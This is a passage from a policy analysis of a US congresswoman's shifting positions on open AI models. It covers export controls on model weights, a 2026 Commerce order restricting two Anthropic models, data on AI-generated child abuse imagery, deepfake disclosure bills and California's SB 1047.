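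Commerce also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open model, since an adversary would have no reason to steal the weaker one. A developer could therefore exempt more closed models from the controls by publishing a more capable open model.

Stable Diffusion would have been exempt even if it had been closed. If 250 of the Nvidia chips used to train it had run at full speed for a month, at about 3 × 10^14 operations a second each, they would have performed roughly 2 × 10^23 operations, about 1/500 of the threshold. Computing power was a reasonable proxy for the military and cyber risks that worried the Commerce Department, but it is a poor one for deepfakes and abusive images, which small models can produce.

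On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. GAO found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later. Commerce formally repealed it in November 2026, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

The replacement took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), it restored earlier licence requirements for chips and added controls on data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to those chips. The repeal presumably ended the control on model weights too, but the official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covered only chips and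 servers.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The models had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use. The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not readily separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone.

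The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had seen a technique that uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but Commerce did not publish the order or its evidence.

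Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may not restrict. It had regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The method is fast and lets officials keep sensitive evidence secret, but it leaves other developers unsure what would trigger the same treatment.

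Sam Liccardo, the Democrat who succeeded Eshoo in the House, wrote to Commerce on 18 June with Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) contains 12 questions and requests answers by 26 June. The four members asked for the legal basis for the order and the evidence of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped the interagency review and public notice required for controls on emerging technologies, and whether other models, including open ones, had similar capabilities and remained unrestricted.

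This last question points to a basic weakness in the order, because blocking Claude would have protected very little if a foreign attacker could get the same help from an open model.

In late June, Commerce let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the order entirely. Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for jailbreak severity, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

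According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they bypassed the administration's voluntary process for testing models before release.

There is no evidence that Eshoo's letter influenced either the 2025 rule or the 2026 order. The order showed that a restriction on foreigners can cut off Americans too, which weakens the objection that export controls cannot address domestic misuse. But it worked only because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. If Commerce had sent Stability AI the same order in September 2022, the company could have closed its service, but anyone who had already downloaded Stable Diffusion could have kept using it.

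## Deepfakes, disclosure and open models: her positions in 2023 and 2024 and what followed

In her September 2022 letter, archived by Vote Smart, Eshoo wrote that people had probably already used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real children. Later evidence shows that offenders make large numbers of such images with AI, though it is less clear how much open models contribute. Eshoo later supported different remedies. Between December 2023 and August 2024, she backed two disclosure bills and signed two letters defending open models against a California safety bill.

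### Evidence on abusive images since 2022

The first big finding was that LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images on the web, included links to child sexual abuse images. Stable Diffusion's developers trained the model on LAION-5B, which Stability AI helped to fund, according to 404 Media. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked part of the list for *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He relied on hash matching, which compares a short code computed from each image with the codes of known abuse images. He found more than 3,200 suspected images, and reviewers later confirmed over 1,000 of them, according to DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023). SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reported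 that the full list probably contained thousands more, because Thiel checked only a subset.

Even so, 3,200 in five billion is less than one image in a million. It is hard to know how much these images added to the model's abilities, since a generator can also combine features of ordinary pictures of children with features of adult pornography. Any company that trained a model, open or closed, on an unfiltered scrape of the web could have had the same images in its data. Outsiders could check LAION-5B only because it was public.

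Open weights matter more when someone tries to fix the problem. According to Fortune (2023), Thiel wanted download sites to stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion that lacked safeguards, and he singled out CivitAI, a site popular with people who make AI images. Stability AI had filtered the training data for later versions more heavily, but many users disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5. A company with a closed model could have withdrawn the old version from everyone at once.

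The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to get them removed, counts AI material separately. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026) put the 2025 total at 8,029 realistic images and videos, 14% more than in 2024. The growth came from video, with about 3,440 AI videos found in 2025. The 26,362% rise reported in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (IWF, 2026) implies that the charity found only 13 in 2024. Analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos, according to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026). More AI images surfaced between January and June 2026 than in all of 2025, according to a news item listed on IWF's *3,500 AI-generated child sexual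 abuse videos discovered last year*.

Children are also reporting sexual images of themselves that they believe someone faked. A British removal service received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the images may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

Eshoo was right about the harm. But the Internet Watch Foundation can count only the images its analysts find, so better searching raises its totals, just as more offending does. The totals also don't identify which model made each image. For both reasons, they can't show how much smaller the problem would be if Stable Diffusion had stayed closed.

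A closed service can also cause this harm. In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, drew investigations in several countries after users got it to undress people in photographs, including some minors. Users did not have to download a model or disable a filter. In 2022 Eshoo had presented DALL-E 2 as the safer alternative to Stable Diffusion, but a closed model is safer only if its developer chooses to restrict it. xAI added restrictions within weeks, first limiting image generation on X to paying users and then announcing a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

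### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

On 22 December 2023, days after Thiel's study, Don Beyer and Eshoo introduced a bill that might have exposed this sort of problem sooner. *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill* (2023), the sponsors' press release in the Falls Church News-Press, noted that foundation models are trained on broad data and can serve many purposes, and that the public generally can't find out what that data was.

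The text of U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023) gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) nine months to write disclosure standards. Developers would have sent some information to the FTC and published some of it themselves. The FTC had to consider requiring:

- the sources, size and makeup of the training data, and how the developer had filtered and labelled it
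- the model's intended uses, known limits and risks
- its results on standard tests, including how it handled questions about medicine, biological synthesis, cybersecurity and elections
- the computing power used to train and run it

"Consider" was a weak word here, because the FTC could have looked at every item and left out the most useful ones.

The bill covered any provider whose model had more than 30,000 monthly users or produced more than 100,000 outputs a month. These thresholds are low, but they suit hosted services better than open models, whose developers can't count what people make on their own machines. The bill only required the FTC to consider whether to write alternative rules for open models.

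The bill probably would not have covered Stable Diffusion. It defined foundation models to include only those that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Fake pornography gravely harms the private individuals it depicts, but it probably isn't that kind of risk. This looks like an oversight, since two of the three copyright lawsuits listed in the bill's findings were against Stability AI.

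The bill never became law. Beyer introduced a successor in March 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) makes most of the list mandatory and drops the security test from the definition. It raises the threshold to ten million monthly users, though a developer can also qualify through downloads, training compute or a model's dangerous abilities.

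The successor bill exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the term. If it means a model whose training data and code are public as well as its weights, the exemption makes little difference, because outsiders can already see most of what the bill would require developers to disclose. If publishing the weights is enough, a developer could keep its training data secret and still be exempt.

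### The 2024 bill on deceptive AI

Eshoo introduced the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, H.R. 7766, on 21 March 2024. Her cosponsors were Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, and two Democrats, Beyer and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. The bill's findings describe a fake Tom Hanks endorsing a dental plan, a fake explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market, and robocalls imitating President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. They also cite a study in which people were only 62% accurate at telling deepfake images from real ones. The findings don't mention sexual images.

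The bill divided the work between four groups:

- Anyone offering a generative AI application would have had to put a machine-readable disclosure in the images, video and audio it made, and take reasonable measures to stop people removing it. The application also had to let users attach a tamper-evident record of the model, the time and the part of the content that AI had made.
- Platforms with at least $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users would have had to show the disclosure clearly, and could not strip it out.
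- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have set up task forces on watermarks, provenance data and labels, including ways to label AI-written text.
- The FTC would have written the detailed rules within two years and treated violations as unfair or deceptive practices. Companies could also comply by following industry guidelines that the FTC had approved.

The duties on companies would have started 90 days after the FTC's rules took effect, so they might have been more than two years away.

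Suppose someone uses a commercial app to make a picture of a mayor taking a bribe. The app records in the file's metadata that the picture was made with AI. The user then posts a screenshot of the picture, which doesn't carry over the metadata, so the platform has no disclosure to show. The platform hasn't broken the bill's rules, because its duties cover only content that still carries a disclosure. The user hasn't either, because the rules apply to app providers and platforms. The FTC could still ask whether the app's maker had taken reasonable measures to prevent the disclosure's removal.

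A watermark in the pixels might have survived the screenshot, and the bill required the task forces to look for watermarks that are hard to remove. But when a watermark fails, labelling can make things worse, because people used to seeing labels may assume that an unlabelled picture is real.

The duty would not have bound someone running an open model at home for their own use, because they aren't offering an application to anyone. It might have reached whoever published the software, since the bill set no minimum size for app providers, but a file of weights is arguably not an application. Users can also delete the marking step from open code. Stable Diffusion's published code, for example, added an invisible watermark that users could remove with a small edit. The bill gave the FTC only its usual jurisdiction, which mostly covers commerce and would leave out many volunteers and nonprofits.

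So the bill would have worked best on ordinary commercial apps. That would still help, because many people who make fakes won't bother to install a model. But the bill would have missed the determined users who worried Eshoo most in 2022, and a label does very little for the person shown in a fake nude picture.

Congress dealt with intimate images separately in the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies whether the image came from an open or closed model, but it punishes publishing the image, not making it.

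### The two bills of 2026

Eshoo's bill lapsed in January 2025 without a markup. In April 2026 Foushee brought it back as H.R. 8479, with Beyer and James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate. The draft on Foushee's website, *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), still has "118H7766" printed at the top, the number of Eshoo's bill in the 118th Congress. It repeats the duties Eshoo's bill set for apps and platforms almost word for word. The Society of Composers & Lyricists thanked Foushee for "reintroducing" the bill (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Foushee, Beyer, and Moylan Introduce the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI*, 2026).

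On 19 May Foushee introduced a second bill with the same name, H.R. 8893. The *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) kept Eshoo's task forces nearly intact but dropped every provision that would have bound companies, including the FTC's role. Committee jurisdiction may explain the split. Eshoo's bill had gone to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, but a bill that only instructs the standards institute can go to Science alone, where Foushee has a seat.

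The committee's rewrite weakened it again. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8893* (2026) would require the institute to support research on detecting and authenticating AI content, but would let its director decide whether to set up task forces. The director could not take money from the institute's other programmes to pay for them, and the whole scheme would end in December 2032.

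The Science Committee approved the bill by 35 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, after an amendment added music and visual content, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026). Adobe, the Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support it. A unanimous vote is much easier to win for research than for duties on companies. The research could still be useful, because a labelling law needs marks that survive a screenshot, but H.R. 8893 would not require apps to add such marks or platforms to show them. Both 2026 bills face the same January 2027 deadline as the CREATE AI Act.

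### The letters against SB 1047

In August 2024 Eshoo opposed SB 1047, an AI bill in her own state. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had written it to reduce the risk that AI would help cause catastrophes, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on the power grid. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test for such dangers, take reasonable steps against them and publish their safety plans, and they could have faced liability for catastrophic harm.

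SB 1047 allowed open models, but its duties would have been harder to meet for a developer who released the weights. Anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and the original developer would have kept some responsibility for modified versions unless someone else's spending on the retraining passed a threshold, set at $10 million in the final text. A cautious company might well have kept its weights private.

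Eight California Democrats in the House, led by Zoe Lofgren and including Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, they argued that methods for measuring AI risks were still "in their infancy" and that the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as disinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. They also called it "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do".

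Four days later, after the State Assembly had amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote on their own to the Assembly's Speaker, Robert Rivas. They welcomed the amendments but still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. They called openness "critical to the transparency and safety of these systems" and warned that the bill would push developers towards closed models and entrench the largest companies. They also argued that a California limit would fail to keep dangerous models out, because someone could release one in another state and Californians could download it. To prevent biological and other weapons, they wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make them.

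They did support the bill's whistleblower protections, its public reporting requirements and CalCompute, a public computing cluster similar in purpose to the national resource Eshoo had proposed.

Wiener had already answered many of these points on 11 August, in reply to an earlier letter from Lofgren. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) said that developers did not have to be able to shut down a model they no longer possessed, for example after an open release. He denied neglecting deepfakes, saying that California usually takes up each problem in its own bill, and listed several bills on deepfakes and labelling then before the legislature. He also argued that waiting for settled standards would mean never passing a law.

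Gandhi replied to the House members in *Setting the Record Straight* on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's co-sponsoring groups. He was surprised that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI were trying to obstruct a state. The group, now called Encode AI, later endorsed Foushee's revival of Eshoo's deepfake bill.

Wiener had a stronger case than Eshoo on deepfakes. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that year, according to Roll Call, including some on deepfakes, data transparency and labelling, while Eshoo's two federal bills on those subjects never left committee. Wiener's answer on open models was less complete. Ending the shutdown duty helped, but Mark Surman, president of Firefox maker Mozilla, still feared that a developer who had done proper safety tests could be liable for harm from someone else's modified version.

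Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings. Eshoo had made a different argument, about openness, so her letters may have mattered more as political cover than for their reasoning. Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that AI rules should be federal (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

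A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill from Wiener, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and provides for CalCompute. These are roughly the parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren and Eshoo had supported.

### Did Eshoo change her mind?

Eshoo appears to have changed her position on open models. In 2022 she blamed Stability AI for what people did with an open model. In 2024 she signed one letter expressing sympathy for developers who couldn't control their users and another describing openness as critical to safety.

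Eshoo can also be read as putting demonstrated harm first all along. She and Lofgren criticized SB 1047 for focusing on "speculative misuse" over problems such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. People were already using Stable Diffusion to make pornography of real people when Eshoo wrote to the White House, whereas nobody had used AI to cause the kind of disaster Wiener had in mind. SB 1047 would not have covered Stable Diffusion, because the model cost less than 1% of the bill's threshold to train.

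Her work on biology fits this reading less well, because AI-designed pathogens were also a speculative risk. She proposed only a study in her 2023 bill, but her 2022 request to look into export controls covered unsafe dual-use models in general.

Eshoo probably still cared about the same harms but lost confidence that restricting releases would prevent them. Her bills suggest this, since the December 2023 bill left open models to the FTC's judgement and the March 2024 bill regulated apps and platforms. Her 2024 point about downloads from other states also counts against her earlier proposal, under which people could still have downloaded models released abroad. The letters are imperfect evidence of her own views, because Lofgren led the opposition and the Science Committee's Democratic staff did much of the analysis. Eshoo does not appear to have withdrawn the 2022 request or explained publicly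 how it fitted with the letters.

The House AI Task Force, on which she sat, reached a similar position in its December 2024 report. It found that open models encouraged innovation and competition, and that the evidence for restricting them was limited. It advised Congress to focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats while continuing to monitor the risks of open models.
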